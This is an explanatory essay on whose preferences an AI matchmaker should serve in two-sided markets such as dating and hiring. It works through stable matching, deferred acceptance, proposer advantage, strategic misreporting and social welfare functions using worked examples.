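# Whose preferences should an AI matchmaker serve when both sides are users?

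## What an AI matchmaker does and whom it acts for

An AI matchmaker is software that pairs people with each other: daters with daters, job seekers with employers, tenants with landlords, kidney patients with donors. In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published an algorithm for pairing members of two groups, and hospitals and school districts have since used versions of it to place doctors and pupils. Shapley and the economist Alvin Roth won the Nobel memorial prize in economics for this line of work in 2012. In the last few years, matchmaking software has also begun to interview people, guess what they want, explain its choices to them and book the meeting.

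Suppose Sam, who is 43, uses a dating service and wants it to show him to Maya. Maya uses the same service and has told it that she would rather not see men over 40. If the service shows her Sam, he gets a chance with her, but she spends time on a profile she asked to avoid. If it leaves him out, he loses that chance without knowing it. The service could compromise, for example by placing him far down her list, but it would still be deciding how much his wish counts against hers. The company running the service also has a stake, since Sam may be about to cancel his subscription.

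Economists call this a two-sided matching market, where participants on each side care who their partner is and a pairing needs consent or suitability on both sides. In kidney exchange, for example, a donor may have no opinion about the stranger who receives the kidney, but blood group or antibodies can still rule the pairing out. A matchmaker is any system that proposes, ranks or assigns pairings in such a market, whatever its technique, so the term covers both the 1962 procedure and a chatbot.

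Much recommendation technology was developed for films and goods. A streaming service only has to estimate how much a viewer will like a film, but a matchmaker also has to estimate whether the other person will say yes. Suppose a dating service puts the chance that Sam would say yes to Maya at 90% and the chance that she would say yes to him at 5%, while for Sam and a third user, Ruth, both figures are 50%. Ranking by Sam's taste alone puts Maya first. But if the two answers are independent, the chance of a mutual yes is 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% with Maya and 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% with Ruth. Ranking by the chance of a mutual yes is probably an improvement, but it isn't neutral, because Sam might prefer a slim chance with Maya to a fair one with Ruth. Maya also has limited time for dates, whereas a million people can watch the same film on the same night.

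### Five roles

"Do what the user wants" gives no instruction when Sam and Maya are both users. It helps to separate five roles, which one person or body may combine or lack:

- The user deals with the matchmaker directly, giving it information and getting proposals back.
- The paying customer gives the operator money.
- The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent, human or AI, ought to act.
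- The person affected is anyone whose prospects the matchmaker changes, with or without an account.
- The operator is the company or public body that runs the matchmaker and sets its objective.

A person who hires a traditional marriage broker is the user, the customer and the principal (the person the broker acts for). Jack & Jill, a hiring service in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, separates these roles by running one AI agent for each side. Jack is free for job seekers, and the company calls it "fiduciary to the candidate", meaning it has a duty to put the candidate's interests first. Jill recruits for companies, which pay for the service. In a job listing, Jack & Jill tells candidates that Jack "works for you" and will pitch them to Jill, which then picks the best people from Jack's network. The candidate is therefore a user and a principal but not a customer, and Jack & Jill runs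 both agents with money from the hiring side alone.

Some people in that market are not users. According to Jack & Jill's *Who is Jill?*, companies can have Jill search public profiles from LinkedIn and other sites. Jill scores the people it finds against the job description, whether or not they have ever dealt with Jack. The operator takes no fee if a company hires one of them. A person with a low score may still have lost something, and has no agent to object.

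The paying customer can also be someone outside the pair. Ditto, an AI dating service for American college students, was free when its co-founder Allen Wang discussed possible charges in KTVU's *UC Berkeley dropouts launch dating service to 'kill Tinder with AI'*. Ditto could charge $15 to $20 per successful date, or take 10% to 15% from the venues where it sends couples. Under the second plan, the customer would be a venue such as a café, which makes its sale whether or not the couple suit each other.

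Operators make rules that can favour one side or part of one side. Bumble long required women to send the first message in heterosexual matches and dropped the requirement on 11 August 2026. *Dating apps are swiping left on the features that made them* (Sataua, 2026) reports an internal survey from 2024 in which 66% of 2,267 American women on Bumble preferred men to initiate. About a third did not express that preference, and the old rule may have suited some of them, so the operator had no single set of women's preferences to serve.

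### Four forms of matchmaker

A central clearinghouse collects preferences or medical data from everyone, computes all the pairings at once and assigns them. American medical residencies work this way, and the doctors and hospitals commit in advance to accept the result. The Gale–Shapley procedure produces a stable matching, roughly one in which no two people would both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

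A recommender such as Tinder or Hinge lets people choose but controls whom they see and in what order. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) describes Chemistry, an AI feature Tinder now has that suggests profiles to fit a user's interests. If Sam is four hundredth in Maya's queue, in practice she will never see him, even though nobody has rejected him.

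In the third form, one conversational AI talks to everybody. Joey, a Californian service, starts with a phone call. When a reporter called it for Axios' *AI wants to be your wingman* (2026), it asked about their politics, what time they had woken up that morning and how often they had spoken with family that week. Bumble is building a matchmaker called Bee, due in early 2027, that will learn users' values and goals in private conversations and tell both people why it paired them. Sam and Maya each confide in a system like this, which then has to write each of them a reason to meet the other. Sometimes Sam will have told it something that Maya would very much like to know.

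The fourth form gives each person a separate AI agent. *Are A.I. Clones the Future of Dating?* (Tan, 2024) described dating executives who pitched AI clones that would date other clones and report back to their owners. The start-up Volar built such avatars and has since closed, according to Partnership on AI's *Love on the Mainframe*. A simpler version is already common, in which daters ask ChatGPT or Claude to draft their messages and interpret the replies. The chatbot then has one principal, the dater, and the person receiving the messages is the counterparty, whom the agent deals with on its principal's behalf. Counterparties don't always like this. Clara Sullivan, a 22-year-old student in Los Angeles quoted by ABC News, would not answer a potential partner if she knew that AI had written the messages.

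Real products mix these forms. Jack & Jill has one agent for each side rather than one for each person, so when two candidates want the same job, Jack pitches for both of them.

### Dating, hiring, housing and kidney exchange

The same matchmaking software would face quite different conflicts in the four settings, because the surrounding facts differ.

| | Dating | Hiring | Renting a home | Kidney exchange |
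|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who consents | Both daters | Employer and candidate, within discrimination law | Landlord and tenant, within discrimination law | Patients and donors, with their doctors' approval |
| Money between the two sides | None | Wages | Rent and deposit | None: almost every country bans payment for organs |
| Who pays the matchmaker | Usually the daters, sometimes advertisers | Usually the employer | Landlord, tenant or both | Health systems, insurers or public funds |
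| Cost of a bad match | A wasted evening; at worst, danger | Months of lost work or pay | A lease that is hard to leave | A failed transplant; at worst, death |
| Does a match end the need? | Yes for both, if the couple last | For the candidate, for a while; the employer returns with the next vacancy | For the tenant, for a while; the landlord returns with the next vacancy | Often for years, though a transplanted kidney can fail |

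Wages and rents help determine who is matched with whom in the middle two columns. An employer who wants a reluctant candidate can offer more money, and the size of the offer shows how much they want the candidate. Sam can't pay Maya to like him, so a dating service must instead infer how strongly people want a match from what they say and do.

The last row bears on the operator's motives. When a dating app creates a lasting couple, it loses two customers. "A success story for a dating app is ultimately deleting it," the media researcher Kathryn Coduto told Sataua. In hiring, employers are generally the side that both returns and pays, which gives an operator two reasons to favour them. Kidney exchange programmes have much less to gain from a patient who stays unmatched, and the stakes are high enough that they choose matches mostly on medical criteria.

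### What daters hand over in 2026

Singapore's FirstDate delegates the least to modern AI. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) began this pilot for unmarried public officers in late September 2026 and soon widened the age range from 21–35 to 21–45 (Ang, 2026, *FirstDate dating pilot by GovTech raises age limit to 45*). Participants fill in a questionnaire, the Gale–Shapley procedure pairs them, and each gets at most one match per cycle. They see the other person's profile, a compatibility score and a personal note, but no photos. Both then have three days to accept, and they receive each other's contact details only if both do. FirstDate is therefore a clearinghouse that, unlike the residency match, only proposes pairings.

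The Gale–Shapley procedure starts from each person's ranking of the people on the other side. FirstDate's participants answer questions about habits and values, and these answers have to be turned into rankings before the procedure can start. Kenneth Tan, a psychologist at Singapore Management University, told Ang (2026), in *Govt staff dating pilot*, that it was difficult to judge how effective the matching would be without knowing how this step works. One participant, a 30-year-old teacher, found the question on dealbreakers too blunt because he would date someone of another religion but would not convert. If the form can't record that distinction, the procedure will find a pairing that is stable under the preferences recorded for him, which differ slightly from his actual ones.

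GovTech, which operates FirstDate, has preferences of its own. It excludes pairings within the same agency, whatever the two people might want. Tan thought the service was more trustworthy because it has no profit motive. That seems right, but a government can have other motives, such as raising the birth rate. Singapore's fertility rate fell to 0.87 births per woman in 2025. According to *Singapore is using a Nobel-winning matching formula to help young government workers* (Sataua, 2026), GovTech describes FirstDate's purpose as supporting singles and does not name births as a goal.

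Known, which launched in San Francisco in February 2026, leaves far more to the AI. Co-founder Celeste Amadon described the process in KTVU's *2 Stanford dropouts raise $10M to change the online dating world*. A new user talks to an AI voice about values and hopes. The system then picks one person at a time, explains why the two fit, and, if both agree, arranges where and when they meet. Joining is free, and users pay $15 when they commit to a match. The fee mainly serves to deter no-shows, which protects the person who would have been left waiting. Amadon also argued, in The Star's *You don't need to swipe right. AI is transforming dating apps* (2025), that charging per date gives the company more reason than a subscription would to get people out on dates. This pricing does reward dates, but it distinguishes a good first date from a poor one only through the feedback that Known collects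 afterwards, which helps to refine later matches, according to SFist's *New AI dating app out of SF* (2026).

Marie Lansley, one of Known's early users, talked to its AI voice for about fifteen minutes about her upbringing, her past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later she received a match with a written case for it. The man was not her type, and she was not keen to pay $15 to meet him, as she recounted in South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). His view of her is not on record. If he was eager, Known had produced a smaller version of the conflict between Sam and Maya, which was resolved because she was free to decline.

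Ditto goes further. Working through text messages, it searches profiles and photos for the traits a student asks for, simulates conversations between possible partners to predict who will get on, and sends the pair a time and place once both agree to meet. "AI can do like 99% of it," Wang told KTVU, referring to the work of sifting through bad dates. Ditto had passed 42,000 users by early 2026, according to Global Dating Insights' *Ditto Raises $9.2M to Expand iMessage College Matchmaking*. In November, *A new way to find a match* (Chang, 2026) reported that Ditto had arrived at the University of Miami, where it offers weekly pairings within the student's own university.

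All three services let people reject a match they are shown, but people have no say over the matches the system never proposes, which is where Ditto's simulations have the most influence. If the model wrongly predicts that Sam would bore Maya, the two never meet, and the system gets no feedback to correct the error.

The operators' success figures don't help much in judging whether both sides are well served. They measure different things, and all of them count a meeting as a success even if only one person enjoyed it. Amadon told KTVU that users had been saying yes to dates 50% of the time. If that is a rate per person and the two answers are independent, only a quarter of proposed pairs agree to meet; if it is a rate per pair, half do. Wang claimed that more than half of Ditto's users had gone on a date through it. Ang reported that the Aphrodite Project, a student service that also uses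 Gale–Shapley, counts more than 107,000 people matched, and that about two in five of them met their match in person.

### Six candidate answers

There are at least six answers to the question of whose preferences should prevail, and they part company over Sam and Maya.

1. The side that asks. Sam made the request, so the matchmaker shows him to Maya. The difficulty is that Maya made a request as well, when she set her age limit.
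2. Both sides equally. The matchmaker weighs his hope against her annoyance, for which it needs a common scale and a formula.
3. The worse-off. If Sam has had no reply in months while Maya has thirty people waiting, he gets the introduction. If strangers have been pestering Maya, the same principle may well protect her.
4. The payer. Sam's subscription buys him a place near the top of her list, and if Maya pays too, the answer gives out.
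5. The operator. The matchmaker does whatever advances the operator's aim, which might be revenue, growth or, for a public body, a policy goal.
6. A public standard. A law or a professional body decides which preferences count at all. Maya may turn away every man over 40, and no law stops her. An American employer who screened out applicants on the same ground would normally break federal law.

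## Stable matching and the side it favours

If Maya spends an evening with Sam, she can't spend it with someone else, so a matchmaker has to consider all its users at once. Economists usually start with a modest requirement called stability. Suppose a dating service pairs Sam with Ruth, and Maya with Tom. Sam would rather be with Maya, but she prefers Tom, so she has no reason to leave him for Sam. If she preferred Sam to Tom, she and Sam would be a blocking pair, meaning two people who would both rather be matched to each other than keep what the matching gives them. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair and gives nobody a partner they would refuse.

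Maya's age limit could mean two things under this definition. If she would refuse any man over 40, no stable matching pairs her with Sam. If she only ranks older men lower, a stable matching can pair her with Sam, as long as every man she likes better than Sam has a partner he likes better than her.

### How deferred acceptance works

Gale and Shapley (2013), in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, the reprint of their 1962 paper, proved that two groups of people always have at least one stable matching. Their proof is a procedure for finding one, now known as deferred acceptance. Each person ranks the people on the other side, leaving out anyone they would refuse. If the men propose, the steps are:

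1. Each man proposes to the first woman on his list.
2. Each woman holds on to the proposer she ranks highest and rejects the rest, along with anyone she would refuse. She doesn't accept anybody yet.
3. Each rejected man proposes to the next woman on his list.
4. Each woman compares the new proposers with the man she is holding, keeps the best and rejects the others.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no rejected man has anyone left to ask. Each woman then accepts the man she is holding.

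In a clearinghouse, software does all of this from the submitted lists, and nobody has to propose in person.

The procedure must end because no man asks the same woman twice. With n men and n women, there can be at most n² proposals.

To see that the result is stable, suppose a man prefers some woman to his final partner. He went down his list in order, so he must already have asked her and been turned down. She rejected him because she found him unacceptable or had someone she preferred, and a woman only exchanges the man she is holding for one she likes more. So she prefers her final partner to him, and the two can't be a blocking pair.

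These results require two separate sides. Gale and Shapley considered four boys, A, B, C and D, who have to share two rooms. A likes B best, B likes C best, C likes A best, and all three put D last. Whoever shares with D would rather share with either of the other two, and one of them likes him best, so no stable arrangement exists. A dating service for gay men or for lesbians draws both partners from a single pool and could run into the same problem.

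### Three stable matchings from one set of preferences

Gale and Shapley's first example has three men and three women with these rankings:

| Men | Ranking | Women | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | w1, w2, w3 | w1 | m2, m3, m1 |
| m2 | w2, w3, w1 | w2 | m3, m1, m2 |
| m3 | w3, w1, w2 | w3 | m1, m2, m3 |

If the men propose, each asks a different woman and the procedure stops after one round. Every man gets his first choice and every woman gets her last. The matching is still stable because, although w1 prefers m2 to m1, for example, m2 already has his first choice. If the women propose, the reverse happens. There is also a third stable matching, which neither version of the procedure produces.

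| Stable matching | Each man gets his | Each woman gets her | Sum of all six ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1–w1, m2–w2, m3–w3 | 1st choice | 3rd choice | 12 |
| m1–w2, m2–w3, m3–w1 | 2nd choice | 2nd choice | 12 |
| m1–w3, m2–w1, m3–w2 | 3rd choice | 1st choice | 12 |

The other three possible matchings are unstable. One pairs m1 with w1, m2 with w3 and m3 with w2. Here m3 and w1 both have their last choice and would prefer each other, so they block the matching.

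Stability therefore narrows six options to three, but gives no reason to favour the men, the women or neither. For college admissions, Gale and Shapley favoured students on what they called the "admittedly vague principle" that students should come first because colleges exist for them. That moral view may be a good one for colleges, but it doesn't carry over to dating, where neither sex exists for the benefit of the other.

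### Why the proposers do best

The proposers' advantage in the one-round example holds in general. When the men propose, every man gets the best partner he could have in any stable matching.

To see why, call a woman "possible" for a man if at least one stable matching pairs them. Suppose a woman rejects a man for whom she is possible, and let the first such rejection be w rejecting m because she prefers m′. Since this is the first, no possible woman has yet rejected m′, so he likes w better than any other woman who is possible for him. Now take a stable matching that pairs m with w. In it, m′ has either nobody or a woman he likes less than w, while w prefers m′ to m. They would block the matching, which contradicts its stability. Hence no woman ever rejects a man for whom she is possible.

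When the men propose, each woman gets the worst partner she could have in any stable matching. Suppose w ends up with m, but some other stable matching would give her a man she likes less. In that other matching, m doesn't have w, who is the best partner he could have in any stable matching, so he would rather be with her. She would rather be with him too, so they would block the matching, which means it isn't stable after all.

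The same opposition holds among all the stable matchings in between. If each man keeps whichever partner he prefers from any two of these matchings, no two men will pick the same woman, the result is another stable matching, and each woman gets whichever of her two partners she likes less. Mathematicians call this structure a lattice, with the men's favourite matching at one end and the women's favourite at the other. Moving towards the men's end leaves every man at least as well off and no woman better off, and moving towards the women's end does the reverse.

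People left without a partner have no stake in which stable matching is chosen, because they are the same people in every one. This result is called the rural hospitals theorem, after American country hospitals that struggled to fill their posts. It holds because any man who has a partner in some stable matching also has one in the men's favourite, where he does at least as well. Any woman who has a partner in the men's favourite also has one in every other stable matching, where she does at least as well. Every matching has as many partnered men as partnered women, so the number of people with partners must be the same in all stable matchings, and they must be the same people.

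If Sam is unmatched in one stable matching, he is unmatched in all of them, so an operator who wants to put the worst-off first can't help him by choosing a different stable matching. The operator would have to tolerate a blocking pair, recruit more women, or persuade someone to rank him higher.

### Who can gain by lying

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the proposing side but not for the other side, where w1, for example, can gain by misreporting hers.

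Suppose the men propose again, but w1 falsely claims that she would accept only m2. She refuses m1, who proposes to w2. Because w2 prefers m1 to m2, she drops m2, who proposes to w3. Because w3 prefers m2 to m3, she drops m3. Then m3 proposes to w1, who refuses him, and to w2, who drops m1 for him. Next, m1 proposes to w3, who drops m2 for him. Finally, m2 proposes to w1, the only woman he has not yet asked, and she accepts. Her lie has given all three women their first choice and all three men their last.

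Roth (1982), in *The Economics of Matching*, proved that no stable rule is strategy-proof for everyone, and the same example shows this. Once w1 submits her false list, she has a partner in at least one stable matching, so by the rural hospitals theorem she has a partner in all of them. That partner must be m2, the only man on her list. She therefore gains from the lie under any stable rule that would otherwise have given her m1 or m3. A stable rule can remove her incentive to lie only by choosing the women's favourite matching for the true lists, and then m1 can gain by claiming that he would accept only w1.

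A stable matching rule can make honesty the best policy for at most one side, and sometimes the operator can't choose which. Roth (1985), in *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem*, showed that no stable procedure does this for colleges, which have several places to fill. The same is true of employers with several vacancies. That seems a decent argument for letting candidates propose in hiring, since a stable rule can make honesty their best policy.

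Lying is also risky. If m2 had refused w1, her false list would have left her without a partner, even though her true list would have got her one. To be confident that the lie would work, she needed to know a lot about five other people's rankings. People rarely know that much, though an AI agent acting for many users might.

### How much it mattered for American doctors

Graduating medical students in the United States apply for hospital training posts called residencies. By the 1940s, hospitals competing for students typically signed contracts with them two years ahead. A clearinghouse, now called the National Resident Matching Program, ended this in the early 1950s. Its algorithm mainly had the hospitals' residency programmes propose to students. In the mid-1990s, student groups and the campaigning organisation Public Citizen objected that this favoured employers, and the clearinghouse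 commissioned a new design from Alvin Roth and Elliott Peranson.

*The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) compares the old algorithm with a new one in which applicants propose, using the preference lists that applicants and programmes submitted in 1987 and from 1993 to 1996. Each year, between 14 and 21 of more than 20,000 applicants, or about 0.1%, would have received a different post under the new algorithm. Most of them would have moved by a single place on their list.

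In 1993 and 1995 everyone affected did better under the new algorithm, as the theorem predicts, but in each of the other three years eight or nine people did worse. The theorem assumes that each applicant wants one job, independently of everyone else. But about 4% of applicants apply as couples who want posts near each other, and some posts require a second, linked post. A better match for one applicant can then displace another. The separate match for thoracic surgeons had none of these complications, and changing the proposing side there would have improved the result for two applicants in each of two years and for nobody in the other three.

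Roth and Peranson (1997), in *The Effects of the Change in the NRMP Matching Algorithm*, attributed the small size of the effect to the limited number of interviews each applicant can attend, since applicants only rank programmes that have interviewed them. In simulated markets with more than 10,000 applicants who each ranked 15 posts at random, fewer than 0.1% got a different match when the other side proposed. The simulations also addressed the concern that real applicants might have submitted strategic lists that hid a larger effect, because the simulated applicants' true preferences were known and the effect was just as small.

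The clearinghouse adopted the applicant-proposing version anyway, and first used it in 1998. Part of the reasoning was that the few applicants affected probably stood to gain more than the programmes stood to lose. A programme may see little difference between its 7th and 17th choices, whereas an applicant has a clear preference between living in Seattle and living in Miami. That is a plausible judgement, but it compares the strength of different people's preferences, which ranked lists don't show.

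### One extra person

The number of people on each side can matter far more than who proposes. Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017), in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, studied markets in which each person ranks everyone on the other side in random order. With n men and n + 1 women, the men get on average about their (log n)th choice in any stable matching, where log is the natural logarithm. The women who find partners get on average about their (n / log n)th. For n = 1,000, the men get roughly their 7th choice and the matched women roughly their 145th.

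Their simulations with 1,000 men show how abrupt the change is:

| Number of women | Men's average choice if men propose | Men's average choice if women propose | Men with more than one possible stable partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 136th | 155th | 12% |
| 1,000 | 7th | 137th | 94.5% |
| 1,001 | 6th | 7th | 12% |

When there are equal numbers of men and women, the average man gets a partner about 130 places higher on his preference list if the men propose than if the women do. If the numbers differ by just one, men do well when they are the smaller group and badly when they are the larger, whichever side proposes.

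One extra woman can have this much influence even though few men would want her in particular. By the rural hospitals theorem, she has to stay single in every stable matching, and a matching that leaves her single is stable only if none of the 1,000 men prefers her to his own partner. That is very unlikely unless nearly all of them have partners near the top of their lists. The effect "ripples through the entire market", as Ashlagi and colleagues put it. The few men who do like her get a better alternative, their partners have to settle for less, and this improves the prospects of the men who like those partners.

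Real markets don't behave this dramatically. Kanoria, Min and Qian (2020), in *Which Random Matching Markets Exhibit a Stark Effect of Competition?*, used high school admissions data from a large American city, with nearly 75,000 applicants for 73,000 places. They removed or duplicated up to 20,000 students, and the share who got their first choice changed only gradually. Short lists again appear to explain this. In their model, with about n people on each side, each person ranks about d people on the other side, and a slight imbalance gives the smaller side a large advantage only if d is greater than about (log n)², or 48 names when n is 1,000. Below this level, both sides get about their √d-th choice, so if everyone lists 25 names, people typically get about their 5th choice.

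A larger imbalance can still matter when lists are short. Potukuchi and Singh, in *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets with Partial Preferences* (2025), conjecture that it starts to matter once the surplus is well above n × e^(−√d), which is about seven people when n is 1,000 and d is 25. They also report that the 2024 residency match had about 50,500 registered applicants for 41,500 posts. At least 9,000 applicants would have gone unmatched whichever side proposed, far more than the 14 to 21 in dispute.

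Agreement about who is desirable also weakens the effect. If all men rank the women identically, the top woman gets her first choice no matter how many women there are. Ashlagi and colleagues found that the short side's advantage shrinks gradually as tastes on each side become more alike, though it remains even with a fair amount of agreement.

An AI matchmaker could well push a market back towards the abrupt case. Lists are short in medicine because interviews take time and money. Software that predicts how much each user would like every other user can produce a complete ranking for everybody with almost no time or money. A service with 1,000 men and 1,100 women that ran deferred acceptance on such rankings might serve the men much better than the women, even if nobody chose to favour them. How far this happens depends on how varied people's tastes are and whether the predictions capture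 that variety.

### Compromises between the two sides

An operator with several stable matchings to choose from doesn't have to pick one side's favourite. Researchers have proposed several compromises:

- The egalitarian stable matching has the lowest sum of ranks across everyone. A computer can find it reasonably fast. But it treats a fall from 1st to 2nd choice as equal to a fall from 50th to 51st, and it may load most of the disappointment onto one side. In the three-couple example it can't choose at all, because every sum is 12.
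- The minimum-regret stable matching makes the worst rank that anyone receives as good as possible. This is quick to compute, and it picks the matching in which everyone gets a second choice. It ignores everybody except the person who does worst.
- The sex-equal stable matching makes the men's total rank as close as possible to the women's. It also picks the second-choice matching. In general, though, it may reject a matching that is better overall because the two sides gain unequally, and no known method finds it quickly in every large market.
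- The median stable matching gives each person the middle one of their partners, when they line up their partners from all the stable matchings in order of preference. Remarkably, the result is itself a stable matching. The obvious way to find it is to list every stable matching, and their number can grow exponentially with the size of the market.

All four give up the guarantee that the proposing side has no reason to lie. Suppose the operator announces that it will choose the second-choice matching. Both w1 and m1 then have a reason to lie, she by listing only m2 and he by listing only w1. If both lie, they end up with nobody, however the other four pair off. The matching is stable according to the submitted lists, but w1 and m1 would each rather have the other than be alone.

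A compromise between the two sides also requires stable matchings that differ from one another. In the residency data and in Ashlagi and colleagues' unbalanced markets, most people have the same partner in every stable matching, so all four rules would give them the same partner as deferred acceptance. To treat the sides more equally in such a market, an operator has to change who takes part or give up stability.

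### Should a matchmaker insist on stability?

Giving it up might be reasonable. An operator could accept a few blocking pairs in return for higher total welfare, for instance. The usual argument against doing so is practical, and it has five premises:

1. In an unstable matching, there are two people who would both rather have each other than keep what they have.
2. They can find this out.
3. Nothing stops them from acting on it.
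4. If they act on it, the partners they leave will look elsewhere, and other people will stop trusting the matching and start making private deals.
5. People then end up worse off than they would have been under a stable matching.

The first premise is true by definition (leaving aside matches that someone would refuse), but only for people's real preferences. When a service infers rankings from a questionnaire, as Singapore's FirstDate does, a matching can be stable under the inferred rankings but have many blocking pairs under users' real preferences.

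In medicine the second premise is easy to satisfy, because the applicant and the hospital have already met at an interview and could learn in one phone call that they both want to switch. There is also fairly good evidence that unstable matching tends to fail. Some regions of Britain's National Health Service matched young doctors with algorithms that produced unstable results, and Roth and Peranson report that these mostly failed and were abandoned. However, there were some exceptions, and the sample is only a handful of regions.

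The third premise fails where someone can enforce the match. Roth gives the example of professional sports drafts, in which a player may negotiate only with the team that drafted him. An unstable assignment can last there as long as the league keeps this rule.

A dating app or hiring platform has no such power over its users, but it can make the second premise false when it controls who meets. Suppose Sam and Maya would prefer each other to the people they are seeing, but the system has never shown either of them to the other. They can't leave together, because neither knows that the other exists. They may become dissatisfied and leave the service, but they'll do so separately and without being able to say why. So the practical argument gives this kind of operator little reason to avoid blocking pairs. The argument has more force where people can meet by other means. FirstDate, for example,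 won't pair people from the same agency, but two colleagues who would have preferred each other can find that out without a questionnaire.

There is also a moral argument for stability, which applies even if nobody finds out that a matching is unstable. When two people would choose each other and only the matchmaker keeps them apart, both are worse off by their own standards, and the operator owes them a reason. It may have one, since their present partners would lose if they left, and someone whom every stable matching leaves unmatched might have a stronger claim to an introduction than either of them. But their ignorance doesn't justify keeping them apart, and an operator that controls who meets will often be able to rely on it.

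## Adding up preferences that conflict

An operator that is prepared to give up stability needs another way to decide which matching is best. Economists start by giving each person a number, their utility, for how good an outcome is for them. A social welfare function turns everyone's utilities into one score, and the matchmaker looks for the matching with the highest score. For n people with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, it could maximise:

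- the weighted sum, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where w₁ is the weight on the first person's utility, and so on;
- Nash social welfare, u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ;
- the welfare of the worst-off, min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).

The matchmaker could also ignore utilities and maximise the number of matches, which is close to what dating services advertise when they count the people they have paired.

Suppose a service has four users and three possible policies.

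| Policy | Utilities | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 10, 1, 1 | 22 | 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 7, 7, 3, 3 | 20 | 441 | 3 |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 256 | 4 |

With equal weights, policy 1 ranks highest by the sum, policy 2 by Nash welfare, and policy 3 is best under the worst-off rule. If all four users have partners under every policy, all three policies produce the same number of matches.

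The sum and the product rank policies 1 and 2 differently because the product depends on percentage changes. When policy 2 replaces policy 1, two users lose 3 points each and the other two gain 2 each, so the sum falls. But the losers keep 70% of their points while the winners triple theirs, and 0.7 × 3 is more than 1, so the product rises.

Each formula looks bad in some extreme case. The sum ranks (30, 0, 0, 0) above policy 1. The worst-off rule ranks policy 3 above (100, 100, 100, 3.9). Nash welfare gives a score of zero to any outcome in which one person has zero, however well everyone else does.

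### Two small gains against two large losses

All these aims can conflict with stability. Suppose A and B are men, C and D are women, and the two people in each possible pair value that pairing equally.

| Pair | Value to each partner |
|---|---|
| A–C | 10 |
| A–D | 9 |
| B–C | 9 |
| B–D | 1 |

| Matching | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C, B–D | 22 | 100 | 1 |
| A–D, B–C | 36 | 6,561 | 9 |

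The second matching scores better on all three measures, but A and C would leave it for each other. If B and D would rather be single than be paired together, the second matching also produces two pairs, while the first produces only one. The only stable matching pairs A with C, so changing which side proposes makes no difference.

Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy (2024), in *Stable Matching as Transport*, showed that in markets like this one, where both partners value a pairing equally, stability implicitly follows a welfare function that gives enormous weight to the couples who do best. In this example, if each extra point of utility doubled a couple's score, the stable matching of A–C and B–D would score 2¹⁰ + 2¹ = 1,026, just above the alternative's 2⁹ + 2⁹ = 1,024.

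Echenique and colleagues also proved that a stable matching in such a market keeps at least half of the best possible total (here it keeps 61%). For any couple in the best matching, at least one of the two must do as well in the stable matching as they would have done together, or they would leave their partners for each other. The guarantee weakens if one partner can value a pairing much more than the other does. The analysis in *Beyond Stability* (2026) implies that if one partner can value it up to k times as much, no guarantee above 1/(k + 1) is possible, which is a tenth when k = 9.

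As individuals, A and C are surely free to pair up and gain 1 point each, even though B and D would lose 8 points each. Nobody thinks A has to stay with D so that B can have C. The operator is in a different position, because it serves all four and chooses before anyone has met. Its estimates are also rough, and an error of one point could erase the whole loss to A and C from being matched with D and B, while barely changing the gain to B and D. It seems reasonable for a service that proposes first dates to suggest A–D and B–C, as long as it doesn't obstruct A and C if they meet anyway.

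The answer should change if A and C would be the love of each other's lives and value each other at 50. The sum then favours the stable matching, by 102 to 36, but Nash welfare still favours separating them, by 6,561 to 2,500, and so does the worst-off rule. This is a fairly strong objection to using either formula without limiting how much one couple can lose to help others. One such limit is a weaker form of stability, in which no two people could both gain more than a set amount by leaving their matches for each other. With the limit at 1 point, the operator could propose A–D and B–C in the original case but not in this one.

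An operator that insists on full stability can still use Nash welfare to choose among the stable matchings. *Fair Stable Matching* (Rasheed, Ghalme and colleagues, 2026) presents a reasonably fast algorithm for this, which gives each person n points for their first choice, n − 1 for their second and so on. In the earlier example with three couples, multiplying everyone's points gives 27 for either side's favourite matching and 64 for the one in which everyone gets their second choice. Nash welfare therefore selects the second-choice matching, although all three have the same sum of ranks.

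Matchings are harder to compute in hiring. Jain and Vaish (2023) proved in *Maximizing Nash Social Welfare under Two-Sided Preferences* that when each firm has two posts, no fast method can always find the matching with the highest Nash welfare, unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are hard turns out to be easy. This is true even if firms and workers value each other only at 0, 1 or 2.

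### Equal weight per person or per side

The argument for neutrality between the two sides is short:

1. Sam and Maya are both users.
2. Users have equal claims on the matchmaker.
3. The matchmaker should therefore weigh their interests equally.

This rules out counting Sam double because he is a man or because he asked first. It allows the sum, the product or the worst-off rule, since with equal weights each gives the same score if two people swap utilities. It also leaves open whether "equally" means equal weight for each person or for each side.

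Suppose a service with 90 men and 10 women is considering removing its daily limit on messages. Each man would gain 1 point from being able to write to more women, and each woman would lose 5 points from receiving too many messages. If the service gives each person equal weight, the change is worth 90 − 50 = +40, so it removes the limit. If it gives each side equal weight, it adds the average change for men to the average change for women and gets 1 − 5 = −4, so it keeps the limit. Weighting by side counts each woman nine times as much as each man.

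Weighting by side, so that men and women have equal total influence, has some appeal. Every match needs one man and one woman, and it seems wrong that women should lose influence merely because more men signed up. But only people have claims, not the sides they belong to. If 80 of 90 men left, each remaining man would count nine times as much, although nothing about him had changed. It is also unclear why the operator should divide users by sex rather than by age or religion, which would produce different weights.

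Giving each person equal weight seems the better reading of neutrality, provided the operator counts all the effects. If the messages drive the women away, the men lose everyone they could have met, and the operator should count that loss too. The 5-point figure may also be too low for women who receive threats.

Nash welfare raises the same issue. *Approximating One-Sided and Two-Sided Nash Social Welfare With Capacities* (2024) pools workers and firms in one geometric mean, so in this market only 10 of the 100 numbers multiplied together would be the women's. Taking a separate mean for each side and multiplying the two would give the women as a group as much influence as the men.

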